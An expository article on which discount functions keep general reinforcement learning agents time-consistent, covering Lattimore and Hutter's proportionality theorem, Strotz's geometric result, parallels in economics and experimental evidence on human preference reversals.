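# Which discount functions make general reinforcement learning agents time-consistent

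## Rewards, discounting and plans that change

A discount function gives each future reward a weight that depends on when the reward will arrive. An agent that discounts chooses the plan with the largest weighted sum of rewards. With some discount functions, called time-inconsistent, the agent later drops its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, begin with this example and note that a rational agent can behave this way, since each choice is the best one by the agent's weights at that moment. Hyperbolic weights, which fall steeply at first and then flatten out, produce such reversals.

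How common the reversal is among people is less clear. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank. But in the standard experiment, subjects answer all the questions on one day, some about near rewards and some about distant ones, and researchers only infer that people would change their minds later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, questioned first-year economics students twice, four weeks apart. Each time, they named the smallest sum for which they would wait a week longer than for $100. The $100 was four weeks away the first time and due immediately the second. Of 117 students, 56 were consistent and named the same sum both times. Another 37 wanted more for waiting once the $100 was due, which is the direction of the reversal in the example,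 and 24 wanted less.

### Agents, environments and policies

Lattimore and Hutter, of the Australian National University, worked out which discount functions avoid such changes of plan. Their results appear in the 2011 paper and in an extended one, *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), the preprint of a 2014 journal article. They work in general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that act for reward in almost any kind of environment.

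Time runs in steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t the agent takes an action a_t from a finite set. It then receives a reward r_t, a number between 0 and 1, and an observation o_t, also from a finite set. The history before step t is everything that has passed between agent and environment:

h = a_1 r_1 o_1 a_2 r_2 o_2 … a_{t−1} r_{t−1} o_{t−1}

A policy π gives an action for every possible history. An environment μ gives the probability μ(r_t o_t | h a_t) of receiving reward r_t and observation o_t after history h and action a_t. For convenience, Lattimore and Hutter assume that the history and action determine the reward, so at each step only the observation is random, though later rewards may depend on it.

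A policy π and an environment μ together determine the probability of every future history, which is the product of the probabilities that μ gives to each reward and observation after the action π prescribes. The expected reward at step i, written R^π(h)_i, is the probability-weighted average of the reward at that step over all these histories. The expected reward sequence of the policy from history h lists these values for every i, with zeros for the steps already past. This sequence is all a discounting agent needs to know about the policy.

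The extended paper gives the example of a diner who eats either pizza or Chinese food each evening. Pizza is worth 1.0 and Chinese food 0.8, but the diner dislikes having the same meal twice running, so a repeated pizza is worth only 0.7 and a repeated Chinese meal 0.5. The policy "always pizza" has the reward sequence 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and so on. The policy "start with pizza, then alternate" has 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and so on, which is better by any reasonable weighting. The usual economic model cannot express this example. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) lists among that model's assumptions that the worth of consumption in one period is independent of consumption in every other. It also quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's admission that yesterday's wine affects today's choice between wine and milk. A history-based setting can express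 the example because the reward for tonight's meal can depend on last night's.

### Weights for future rewards

An agent that may live forever cannot simply add up its rewards, because the sum may be infinite. "Always pizza" and "alternate" both add up to infinity, so their sums don't show which is better. Giving later rewards less weight can keep the sums finite. Practitioners also discount for other reasons. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) mentions that a discount can represent an unknown end to the task, and that it generally reduces the errors and variance that distant rewards bring into learning.

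Samuelson introduced the discounted sum into economics in 1937. In the form that Lattimore and Hutter give it, the value at time k of a sequence of expected rewards is

V_k = d_0 r_k + d_1 r_{k+1} + d_2 r_{k+2} + … = Σ_{t≥k} d_{t−k} r_t

where the weight d_{t−k} depends only on the delay between now and the reward. Samuelson's own version was narrower. He let the weights fall at a constant rate, "for simplicity", as Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, quote him, and he stressed that the assumption was arbitrary. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, he was after a way to measure utility, and the theory of choice over time came out as a by-product. He did notice that a person with these weights who discounts afresh at every moment goes on making the same spending decisions as at the outset.

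In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied what happens with other weights. His consumer spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time, under complete certainty, and may reconsider the plan at any later date. Strotz found that the consumer will generally depart from the plan, even when every expectation has come true, because the weight given to a date depends on how far away it is and not on the calendar. He used champagne on 26 September as an example. If that day counts for more because it is the drinker's birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if its weight depends on how far off it is, the weight changes every day.

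Lattimore and Hutter keep the weighted sum but let the weights change with the age of the agent:

V_k = Σ_{t≥k} d^k_t r_t

The agent at time k gives the reward at time t the weight d^k_t, and these weights form the discount vector d^k. The discount matrix has the vectors d^k for all k as its columns. The agent at each time k can be treated as a separate self, since two selves of one agent may rank the same policies differently. For the self at time k, the value of a policy π from history h is the sum of R^π(h)_i times d^k_i over all i. Multiplying d^k by a positive number scales every value by the same factor, so only the ratios between its weights affect how that self ranks policies.

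A discount matrix is sliding when the weight depends only on the delay t − k, that is, when d^k_{k+t} = d^1_{1+t} for all k and t. The agent then uses the same list of weights throughout its life, shifted by one place at each step. Samuelson's formula and Strotz's analysis both use sliding discounting.

There are good reasons to drop the restriction. People seem to grow more far-sighted with age. Children plan a few months or at most years ahead, while adults think about retirement. Strotz also remarked that children discount the future most steeply. Halevy asked 117 students to choose between $100 that day and a larger sum a week later, then repeated the question four weeks later, and 64 of them answered differently. This need not mean that their discounting had changed. About a third of the 64 took the immediate money whatever later sum was offered, in at least one list where the earlier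 payment was immediate, which looks more like a shortage of cash.

The other reason is that artificial agents often have to explore. An agent facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds can learn which pays best only by trying them, which can mean giving up reward now. An agent that discounts geometrically, by a constant factor per step, has no incentive to experiment beyond a certain point, because the benefit of knowing more comes too late to count for much. It may therefore settle on an inferior machine, and its shortfall against the best machine then grows in proportion to the time played. Other known methods keep this growth logarithmic. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under certain conditions a Bayesian agent with a more far-sighted discount also keeps it sublinear. An agent may therefore explore better if its effective horizon, which is how far ahead it must look to cover nearly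 all of its discount weight, lengthens with age. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) uses the same age-dependent model for AIμ, an idealised agent that maximises expected value in an environment it knows.

Letting the weights change with age can cause an agent to change its plans. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that discount geometrically at every step, but with a factor that varies from step to step. Suppose the factor is 0.95 at time 1 and 0.75 at time 2, and the agent can have a reward of 0.5 at time 2 or of 0.6 at time 3. At time 1 the earlier reward is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the later one 0.95² × 0.6 ≈ 0.54, so the agent plans to wait. At time 2 the earlier reward is worth 0.5 and the later one 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the agent takes the earlier one.

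Six discount functions recur in the literature. The weights below are for t ≥ k.

| Discount | Weight d^k_t | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (receding) horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | H, the number of steps that count |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | m, the step from which nothing counts |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + κ(t − k)) | κ > 0; smaller is more far-sighted |
| Geometric | γ^t | γ between 0 and 1 |
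| Power | t^(−β) | β > 1 |
| No discounting | 1 | none |

The geometric weight γ^t is also often written as γ^(t−k), counted from the present. The two differ by the factor γ^k, which is the same for every reward that the self at time k considers, so they produce the same rankings. With that rescaling the geometric discount is sliding, as are the constant horizon, the hyperbolic discount and no discounting at all. Fixed lifetime and power discounting tie the weight to the date t and lie outside Samuelson's model. Geometric weights can describe an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. Shane Legg and Hutter argued for no discounting in 2007 on the grounds that the environment can build in the preference for early rewards by itself, for instance by giving smaller rewards later. A separate discount matrix, however, lets the designer directly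 set how short-sighted the agent is.

### What time consistency requires

In the extended paper, a discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if, in every environment and for every pair of times k and j, the policies that are optimal under d^k are exactly those that are optimal under d^j. The comparison covers only histories that reach at least as far as the later of the two times, a restriction that is explicit in the 2011 paper and implicit in the extended one. An agent with such a matrix can recompute its best policy at every step and will never have a reason to abandon the old one. If the matrix is inconsistent, there is at least one environment in which the agent's earlier self intends an action that a later self rejects. There may be few such environments, and an inconsistent agent may never encounter one, so the definition has to cover all environments. Lattimore and Hutter's main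 result is that a matrix is time-consistent exactly when every later discount vector is proportional to the first on the rewards still to come.

The 2011 definition compared single policies instead of sets of optimal policies. Each self had one designated optimal policy, chosen by "some arbitrary rule" where several were equally good, and the selves were consistent if their designated policies gave the same actions. This can give the wrong result when policies tie. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and either move brings a reward of 0.5 and nothing afterwards. Both moves are optimal for every self, but if the rule picks left for one self and right for the next, the selves count as inconsistent even though their preferences are the same. The definition can also miss a real difference in preferences, because the rule may pick left both for a self that is indifferent and for a later self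 that strictly prefers left. Comparing whole sets avoids both errors, since two indifferent selves have the same set of optimal policies, while a self that strictly prefers left has a smaller set than an indifferent one.

For sliding discounts, consistency can also be defined without policies. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a discount function d(0), d(1), d(2), … as consistent if, whenever one reward sequence beats another under these weights, it also does so under the weights d(n), d(n+1), d(n+2), … for every n. Taken literally, this compares how a single self ranks two sequences that start now with how it ranks them when both start n steps later. Under a sliding discount, this is equivalent to comparing the present self with the self n steps later, which applies the weights d(0), d(1), … to rewards that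 the present self weights by d(n), d(n+1), …. Ranking sequences is also nearly equivalent to ranking policies, because one can always build an environment that offers a choice between just two reward sequences.

All of this presupposes that optimal policies exist, and for some discounts they may not. Lattimore and Hutter therefore assume that value in the far future vanishes. Take the self at time k, and ask how much value, by its weights, a policy can still expect to collect from step t onwards. In the extended paper the assumption is that the largest such amount over all policies tends to zero as t grows:

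lim_{t→∞} sup_π Σ_h P(h | π) V^π_{d^k}(h) = 0

where the sum runs over the histories h before step t, P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h under π, and V^π_{d^k}(h) is the value still to come from there.

If the weights in d^k have a finite sum, the assumption holds in every environment. No reward exceeds 1, so the value still to come after step t is at most d^k_t + d^k_{t+1} + …, and the tail of a convergent sum goes to zero. The constant horizon, fixed lifetime, geometric and power discounts all have finite sums. Hyperbolic weights do not (with κ = 1 they add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), and neither do the constant weights of no discounting. For these two, the assumption restricts the environments to those that give less and less reward as time goes on, whatever the agent does. Alternatively, raising the denominator of the hyperbolic weights to a power slightly above 1 makes them summable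 and changes their shape little. Environments that satisfy the assumption are called admissible, and "every environment" in the definition of consistency means every admissible environment. This restriction has little effect on the theory, because the proof of the main theorem needs only environments that give one reward and then nothing, and these are admissible under any discount.

The 2011 paper made the weaker assumption that the value still to come vanishes for each policy taken separately, which does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent that does not discount can accept an offer once, and the offer is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, with no reward after it accepts. Under any one policy, the value still to come drops to zero, because the agent either has accepted or never will. Yet no policy is optimal, since accepting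 one step later always brings a little more and never accepting brings nothing. The stronger assumption excludes this environment, because at every step some policy still has almost a full unit of reward ahead of it. With that assumption and finitely many actions and observations, Lattimore and Hutter prove that every discount vector has an optimal policy.

An agent whose discount matrix is inconsistent has optimal policies for each of its selves, but they conflict, and there is more than one way to act in that position:

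- The committed plan is the policy that is optimal for the first self, followed for ever.
- The naive policy re-optimises at each step with the current discount vector, as if the agent would keep to the new plan; Lattimore and Hutter call it the mixed policy.
- A sophisticated policy is one under which no self gains by changing its own action, given what the later selves will do.

Strotz had already described all three behaviours in consumers. A consumer who does not see the inconsistency is a "spendthrift". One who sees it may bind himself in advance, like Ulysses at the mast in the article's epigraph. If he cannot, he may look for the best plan among those he will actually follow.

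## The condition for consistency when the discount changes with age

Checking a discount matrix for consistency directly from the definition would mean comparing optimal policies in every admissible environment. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it is enough to look at the weights. By their theorem, a discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if for each k there is a positive number α_k such that

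d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for all t ≥ k

The self at time k may multiply all the first self's remaining weights by a common factor, but it may not change their ratios. If the first self gives step 11 half the weight of step 10, so must every self up to the tenth. Weights on steps before k don't matter, because those rewards are already past. Strotz had the same idea in 1955. If the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, a person will divide consumption between those two years in 1957 just as they decided to in 1956.

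For example, suppose the first self's weights are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 for the first four steps and zero after that. The table shows two possible second selves.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second self, proportional | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Second self, sliding | – | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The proportional second self has the first self's weights multiplied by α_2 = 1.25, so for both selves a reward at step 3 counts half as much as one at step 2. The sliding second self restarts the first self's list of weights at step 2, so for it a reward at step 3 counts 0.8 times as much as one at step 2.

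### Proportional weights give the same choices

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the condition holds, and take any history h after which the next action falls at step k or later. The expected reward sequence of a policy π from h has zeros for all the steps already past, so only weights from step k onwards affect the policy's value:

V^π_{d^k}(h) = Σ_{i≥k} d^k_i R^π(h)_i = α_k Σ_{i≥k} d^1_i R^π(h)_i = α_k V^π_{d^1}(h)

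The self at time k therefore assigns every policy α_k times the value that the first self assigns it. Since α_k is positive, both selves rank the same policies highest, including any that tie. The same holds for the self at any other time j, so in any environment the selves at k and j have the same optimal policies from every history that reaches both times.

The factor has to be positive because a factor of zero would make all policies tie and a negative one would reverse their order. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter required only that the factor be a real number. This was equivalent because they also required every self to give a positive weight to at least one step still to come.

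### The two-option environment

For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter show that if two selves weight the future in different proportions, some environment makes them disagree. They use an environment with a single choice, at step k. The agent can have a reward r at step t1 or a reward of 1 at a later step t2, and there are no other rewards. A self with weights d values the first option at r × d_{t1} and the second at d_{t2}. It prefers the earlier reward exactly when

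r > d_{t2} / d_{t1}

Dividing by d_{t1} requires that weight to be nonzero, so the proof deals with zeros first. Suppose the first self gives some step t ≥ k a positive weight, the self at k gives it none, and the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at step t and no reward. Both options are worth zero to the self at k, so both are optimal for it, but only the reward is optimal for the first self. The two selves therefore have different sets of optimal policies, and the matrix is inconsistent. The argument also works with the two selves exchanged, so in a consistent matrix the two vectors have their zeros at the same steps from k onwards. The sliding second self in the table fails this test because it gives step 5 a weight of 0.3 and the first self gives it none.

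This part of the proof relies on comparing sets of optimal policies. An agent with a constant horizon of H = 1 cares only about the reward at the current step. Its first self is indifferent to everything from step 2 on, so no later choice can conflict with its preferences. Its discount matrix is still inconsistent by the extended paper's definition, because the second self does care what happens at step 2. The 2011 definition could count the same selves as consistent, given a suitable rule for breaking ties.

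Now suppose the two vectors have their zeros in the same places but are not proportional from k onwards. They can't both be zero throughout, or any factor would do. Pick a step where both are positive, and let α be the weight of the self at k divided by the first self's weight there. Because the vectors are not proportional, there is another step where the same division gives a different number. Call the earlier of these two steps t1 and the later one t2. The two selves then have different ratios between them:

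d^k_{t2} / d^k_{t1} ≠ d^1_{t2} / d^1_{t1}

If r is midway between the two ratios, it is larger than one self's ratio and smaller than the other's. One self then strictly prefers the earlier reward, and the other strictly prefers to wait. This cannot happen if the matrix is consistent, so its vectors must be proportional.

In the table, take k = 2, t1 = 2 and t2 = 3. The first self's ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, the sliding second self's ratio is 0.8, and their midpoint is r = 0.65. The first self values the early reward at 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 and the later one at 0.4, so it plans to take the early one. At step 2, the sliding second self values them at 0.65 and 0.8, so it waits for the later one. The proportional second self values them at 0.65 and 0.5, so it takes the early reward as planned.

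The published proof needs two corrections. If weights rise with time, the midpoint r can exceed 1, the largest reward the setting allows. Dividing both rewards by r fixes this. With ratios of 1.2 and 1.6, for instance, r = 1.4, and the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at the earlier step and 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 at the later one. The proof's last sentence also swaps the two policies, though the inequalities before it are correct.

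In their 2011 proof, Lattimore and Hutter instead chose the rewards r_1 and r_2 so that the first self was indifferent between them. They argued that the self at k must then be indifferent too, which forces its ratio to be the same. Geometrically, a self is indifferent when the pair (r_1, −r_2) is at right angles to its pair of weights. If (r_1, −r_2) is at right angles to both selves' pairs of weights, those pairs point along the same line. But the 2011 definition doesn't show whether a self is indifferent. Setting r at the midpoint avoids this problem because neither self is then indifferent.

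### Weights tied to the calendar

The theorem also implies that any list of weights w_1, w_2, w_3, … for the calendar dates gives a consistent discount if each self uses the part of the list still ahead of it, so that d^k_t = w_t for all t ≥ k. The condition then holds with every α_k equal to 1. Lattimore and Hutter say computer scientists had already analysed weights of this form when their sum is finite. The theorem adds that every consistent matrix has this form, apart from scale. The list is the first self's weights, and each later self has the tail of that list multiplied by a factor that affects no choice.

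The return in *Decoupling Time and Risk* follows the recipe. At time t it is

G_t = (1/d_t) (d_t R_{t+1} + d_{t+1} R_{t+2} + d_{t+2} R_{t+3} + …)

up to a fixed final step. Here d_0, d_1, d_2, … is a single list for the whole run, and R_{t+1} is the reward for the action at time t. Dividing by d_t gives the next reward a weight of 1 and changes no ranking by expected value. Suppose the list is hyperbolic in shape: 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. At time 0 the agent gives the second reward half the weight of the first. At time 9 the rest of the list begins 1/10, 1/11, so the agent gives the second reward 10/11 of the weight of the first. A sliding hyperbolic agent would start again with 1 and 1/2 at time 9.

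An agent built this way has to know the current time, because the best action in the same situation may differ between time 0 and time 9. Lattimore and Hutter's setting already provides this information, since a policy depends on the whole history and the length of the history gives the time.

The discount rate can therefore vary freely from date to date without making the agent time-inconsistent. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagines planning in 2008 for the consumption of an eight-year-old daughter. The plan uses a rate of 10% a year until 2015 and 5% from 2015 to 2025, because the daughter's impatience should change as she grows up. In 2014, the rate for the year from 2015 to 2016 is still 5%, so there is no reason to revise the plan. Inconsistency would arise if Rasmusen always applied 10% to the next seven years, whichever they were. The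 rate for the year from 2015 to 2016 would then be 5% as seen from 2008 and 10% as seen from 2014.

One self's weights therefore can't show whether an agent is consistent, because any list of weights can belong to the first self of either a consistent or an inconsistent matrix. Rasmusen shows this with the weights 1/(1 + 0.1t), which are the same at the outset whether t is a date or a delay. A subject whose answers on one day fit a hyperbola perfectly may still be consistent. The only way to tell is to ask about the same dates again later, as Halevy did.

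### Environments in which the selves agree

Whether an inconsistent agent changes its plans depends on the available rewards. In the table's example, the first self and the sliding second self disagree about rewards at steps 2 and 3 only when the earlier reward is between 0.5 and 0.8 times the later one. Both selves take the earlier reward if this ratio is 0.9, and both wait if it is 0.3. For the agent in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* whose factor drops from 0.95 to 0.75, the range is 0.75 to 0.95. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a reward of 100 and one of 110 a step later, and it changes its mind because 100 / 110 ≈ 0.91 is within that range. With an early reward of 80, the ratio would be 0.73 and the agent would wait as planned.

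Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, looked for reversals in a simulation. At every step their agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which it received only on the sixth step of work in a row. They tried eleven hyperbolic discounts, with κ from 1 to 3, and counted the actions that differed from the plan made one step earlier. Ten of the eleven agents never departed from that plan. The agent with κ = 1.8 departed from it 200 times, because at each step it took the 4 and planned to start working towards the 1,000 at the next.

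The weights alone don't explain that exception. For any κ in this range, putting off the start by one step gains 4 and loses between about 10 and 24 in discounted value. An exact planner would therefore set out at once and never reverse its plan under any of the eleven discounts, although all of them are inconsistent. The weights also don't explain why the agents with κ below 1.8 took the 4 every time. The agents planned by an approximate search that sampled possible futures, which may have affected both results.

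### The same condition in economics

Economists arrived at the condition by studying saving. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, considers a consumer in continuous time who has a stock of capital, earns interest on it at a constant rate and spends it by some final date T. With k for the date of decision and t for the date of consumption, the consumer at date k chooses a consumption path c to maximise

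V(c, k) = ∫_k^T v(c(t), t, k) dt

where v is the satisfaction from consuming c(t) at date t, as judged at date k. The consumer plans again at later dates without having foreseen it. Drouhin calls the consumer time-consistent if the new plan always agrees with the old one, for every interest rate and every initial capital. The model leaves out uncertainty, because a consumer who receives news may have good reason to change plans. Lattimore and Hutter can allow for chance because a policy already contains an action for every possible piece of news.

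Drouhin proves that the consumer is consistent exactly when

v(c, t, k) = α(k) w(c, t) + γ(t, k)

with α positive. No choice affects the last term, since it doesn't depend on consumption. In the most common models v is a discount weight multiplied by a fixed utility, f(t, k) u(c), and the condition becomes

f(t, k) = α(k) β(t)

For consistency, the discount weight must be the product of a function α(k) of the decision date k and a function β(t) of the consumption date t. This is the continuous-time version of Lattimore and Hutter's condition, with α(k) in place of α_k and β(t) in place of d^1_t. The weight k/t factors this way, although it falls hyperbolically with t. Drouhin's *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (2009) had already pointed out such cases. The usual hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) does not factor.

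The proof starts from the slope of the best consumption path:

c′(t) = (interest rate − Θ) / ρ

Here Θ is the consumer's own discount rate, the rate at which the value of a little extra consumption falls as its date moves further off, and ρ measures how quickly that value falls as consumption rises. If plans made at different dates k agree, they have the same slope at every t, whatever the interest rate. At an interest rate of zero, this means that Θ/ρ can't depend on k. Comparing this slope with the slope at an interest rate of one shows that 1/ρ can't depend on k either, so neither can Θ. When v is a weight f times a fixed utility, Θ is −∂ ln f / ∂t. If this doesn't depend on k, then ln f is a function of t plus a function of k, so f is a function of t times a function of k.

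Varying the interest rate here, like varying r in the two-option environment, changes the terms on which the agent can trade an earlier reward for a later one, until any difference between the selves affects a choice. Drouhin doesn't have to deal with ties, because satisfaction rises more and more slowly with consumption, so the agent has only one best plan at each date.

Drouhin credits the first proof for weights of the form f(t, k) to Burness's *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making* (1976) and says the paper has attracted very little attention. Lattimore and Hutter don't cite it. Burness applied the result to consumers with uncertain lifespans. Let S(t) be the probability at birth of surviving to date t. A consumer alive at date k survives to t with probability S(t)/S(k), which is a function of t times a function of k, as the condition requires. Lattimore and Hutter's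 version covers much more than saving, including random environments, rewards that depend on earlier actions and weights that drop to zero. They also expect their proof to carry over to continuous time with almost no changes.

Drouhin traces the condition further back, to Strotz. In Strotz's model the discount weight depends only on the delay, but the utility u(c, t) may vary freely with the calendar date. Strotz found that the weight must be geometric, γ^(t−k), which equals γ^t divided by γ^k. The factor γ^t can become part of the utility for date t, and dividing by γ^k only rescales the total, so the result is a sum of utilities that depend on the calendar date, not the delay. Drouhin therefore calls the exponential form in Strotz's result a "mathematical artefact", although later economists often concluded that no other discounting is consistent.

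## Why a discount that depends only on delay must be geometric

A time-consistent agent may weight calendar dates in any way. But under a sliding discount, the agent must apply the same list of weights at every time, counting from the present. Lattimore and Hutter show that such an agent is consistent only if the weights are geometric.

Because the discount is sliding, the second self gives step t + 1 the weight that the first self gives step t:

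d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t

Because the matrix is consistent, the second self's weights are also the first self's weights multiplied by a positive number α_2:

d^2_{t+1} = α_2 d^1_{t+1}

The two right-hand sides must be equal, so

d^1_{t+1} = (1/α_2) d^1_t

Each weight is the previous one times 1/α_2. With γ = 1/α_2, the whole list is d^1_t = γ^{t−1} d^1_1, which is geometric discounting. Conversely, a sliding geometric discount is always consistent, because the weight γ^{t−k} that self k gives step t is γ^{1−k} times the first self's weight γ^{t−1}. (The 2011 paper has α_1 in place of α_2 and inverts it in one line. Taken literally this would make γ equal to 1, since α_1 always is.)

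The first two weights therefore determine all the others. If a sliding agent gives the current step a weight of 1 and the next step 0.8, consistency requires 0.64 for the step after that, then 0.512, and so on. The first self in the earlier table gave its third step a weight of 0.4, so its sliding successor had to disagree with it.

Strotz proved the continuous-time version for a consumer planning consumption over time. Let λ(t − k) be the weight that the consumer at date k gives to date t, and let m(t) be the extra satisfaction from consuming slightly more at t. Under the best plan made at date k, λ(t − k) m(t) is the same at every date t. If it were higher at one date than at another, the consumer could gain by moving some consumption to the date where it was higher. If the plan made at date 0 is still the best at date k, both λ(t) m(t) and λ(t − k) m(t) must be constant from k onwards,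 so their ratio, λ(t)/λ(t − k), can't depend on t. If this holds for every k, λ falls at a constant proportional rate, so λ(t) = γ^t. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

Strotz's proof depends on the consumer reconsidering the plan continuously. A consumer who reconsidered only once a year could have weights that rise and fall within each year and still be time-consistent, as long as the same pattern recurred every year at a constant fraction of its previous size. Otherwise the result is very general. Satisfaction can depend on past and future consumption, and the constraints can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that the date of decision affects neither.

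### Factors of one, above one and zero

The derivation allows any positive γ, but Lattimore and Hutter's geometric discount has γ between 0 and 1, so the cases outside that range need separate treatment.

With γ = 1, the agent doesn't discount. Its selves all have the same weights, so it satisfies the condition, but this is meaningful only in admissible environments. In other environments, all its policies may have infinite value, in which case no self can rank them. Strotz's consumer doesn't have this problem because the planning period is finite.

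With γ above 1, rewards count for more the later they come. Lattimore and Hutter exclude this by requiring every weight to lie between 0 and 1. Even if the first weight is a millionth, a factor of 1.1 per step takes the weights above 1 after 145 steps. This requirement isn't needed to prevent changes of plan, since the weights of successive selves would still be proportional with γ above 1.

A factor of zero gives the list 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which is the constant horizon with H = 1. As the previous section showed, an agent with this discount never reverses a strict preference, and its only inconsistency comes from indifference.

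Any other sliding list that contains both zeros and positive weights produces strict reversals. If the list is 1, 1, 0, 0, …, the first self prefers 0.5 at step 2 to 1 at step 3, because it gives step 3 zero weight, while the second self prefers to wait for the 1. If the list begins 1, 0, 0.5, the first self prefers any reward at step 3 to any reward at step 2, and the second self has the opposite preference. A list of only zeros is trivially consistent, because every policy has the same value.

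### A geometric discount whose rate changes

An agent can discount geometrically at every age and still be time-inconsistent, like the agent in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* whose discount factor drops from 0.95 to 0.75. The table shows the values that change its preference between a reward of 100 at step 3 and one of 110 at step 4.

| Time of evaluation | Factor | 100 at step 3 | 110 at step 4 | Preferred |
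|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95³ × 100 ≈ 85.7 | 0.95⁴ × 110 ≈ 89.6 | 110 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75² × 100 ≈ 56.3 | 0.75³ × 110 ≈ 46.4 | 100 |

An agent with a factor of 0.75 at both times would prefer the 100 throughout. At time 0 it would value the two rewards at about 42.2 and 34.8.

The discount factor is the ratio between consecutive weights, so an agent that discounts geometrically at every age is time-consistent only if its factor stays the same as it ages. In Rasmusen's example of the daughter, by contrast, the rate depends on the year being discounted, not on when the plan is made.

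A hyperbolic agent uses the same list of weights at every age, and it is inconsistent because the ratio between neighbouring weights varies along that list. The changing geometric agent has a constant ratio along each list, but its list changes with age. The paper's introduction credits Strotz with showing that only geometric discounting with a constant factor is consistent. That is true of sliding discounts, but the changing geometric agent doesn't have one, so we need the more general condition to show that it is inconsistent.

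### Stationarity, time invariance and consistency

Halevy separates three properties that economists had often conflated. The properties concern pairs of dated payments, such as x after a delay of a and y after a delay of b.

- Preferences are stationary if putting off both payments by the same amount of time doesn't change how one self ranks them.
- Preferences are time-invariant if the selves at all ages rank the payments in the same way when the delays, counted from each self's own present, are the same.
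- Preferences are time-consistent if the selves at all ages rank the payments in the same way when the calendar dates are the same.

Halevy's experiment with the economics students measured all three. Let A be the smallest sum a student would accept in one week instead of $100 immediately. Let B be the smallest sum the student, asked on the same day, would accept in five weeks instead of $100 in four weeks. Let C be the student's answer to the first question when asked again four weeks later. Stationarity requires A = B, time invariance requires A = C, and consistency requires B = C. Any two of these equations imply the third, and Halevy's general proof works the same way.

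For an agent that adds up weighted rewards, stationarity means that each self's weights fall by a constant factor per step. Time invariance means that the discount is sliding, apart from scale. Lattimore and Hutter's result for sliding discounts is therefore one of Halevy's three implications, that time invariance and consistency together give stationarity. The result also rules out any discount with exactly two of the properties:

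| Discount | Stationary | Time-invariant | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, constant factor | yes | yes | yes |
| Geometric, changing factor | yes | no | no |
| Sliding hyperbolic | no | yes | no |
| Power | no | no | yes |

Halevy found all these combinations in an experiment with people. About three-quarters of the consistent subjects had stationary preferences, but so did about half of the inconsistent ones. Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced stationarity into economics in 1960, knew that it differs from consistency. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, quote a 1964 paper in which Koopmans and two co-authors point out that their postulates are about "only one ordering", the one that guides present decisions. Millner and Heal also extend Halevy's result from single payments to streams of consumption.

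### Is geometric discounting the only rational kind?

Many economists came to treat geometric discounting as the rational standard. Samuelson had not claimed that it was, and Frank Ramsey, another pioneer of the model, called discounting "ethically indefensible". In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023, first circulated as *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*), the philosopher Craig Callender traces the change to Strotz's theorem. He quotes a 2016 textbook that calls the axioms behind geometric discounting the "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

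Strotz, however, found nothing "patently irrational" about people whose best plan keeps changing, as long as they take the coming changes into account. He supposed that most people start life with a non-geometric discount function and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if it were geometric. He asked what discount rate they should learn and whether anyone should teach it to them, but admitted he couldn't answer.

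To conclude from the theorem that rational agents must discount geometrically, one must assume that rationality requires both time consistency and a discount that depends only on delay. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

The usual defence of consistency is that others can exploit an agent that reverses its preferences. Suppose the agent whose factor drops from 0.95 to 0.75 starts with a claim to the 100 at step 3. At time 0 it would pay 1 to exchange this for the 110 at step 4, and at time 1 it would pay another 1 to change back, leaving it with its original claim and a loss of 2. A common justification for discounting is that a person is less closely connected to their distant future self. Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that the standard version of this justification supports only a form of discounting that is irrational because others can exploit it.

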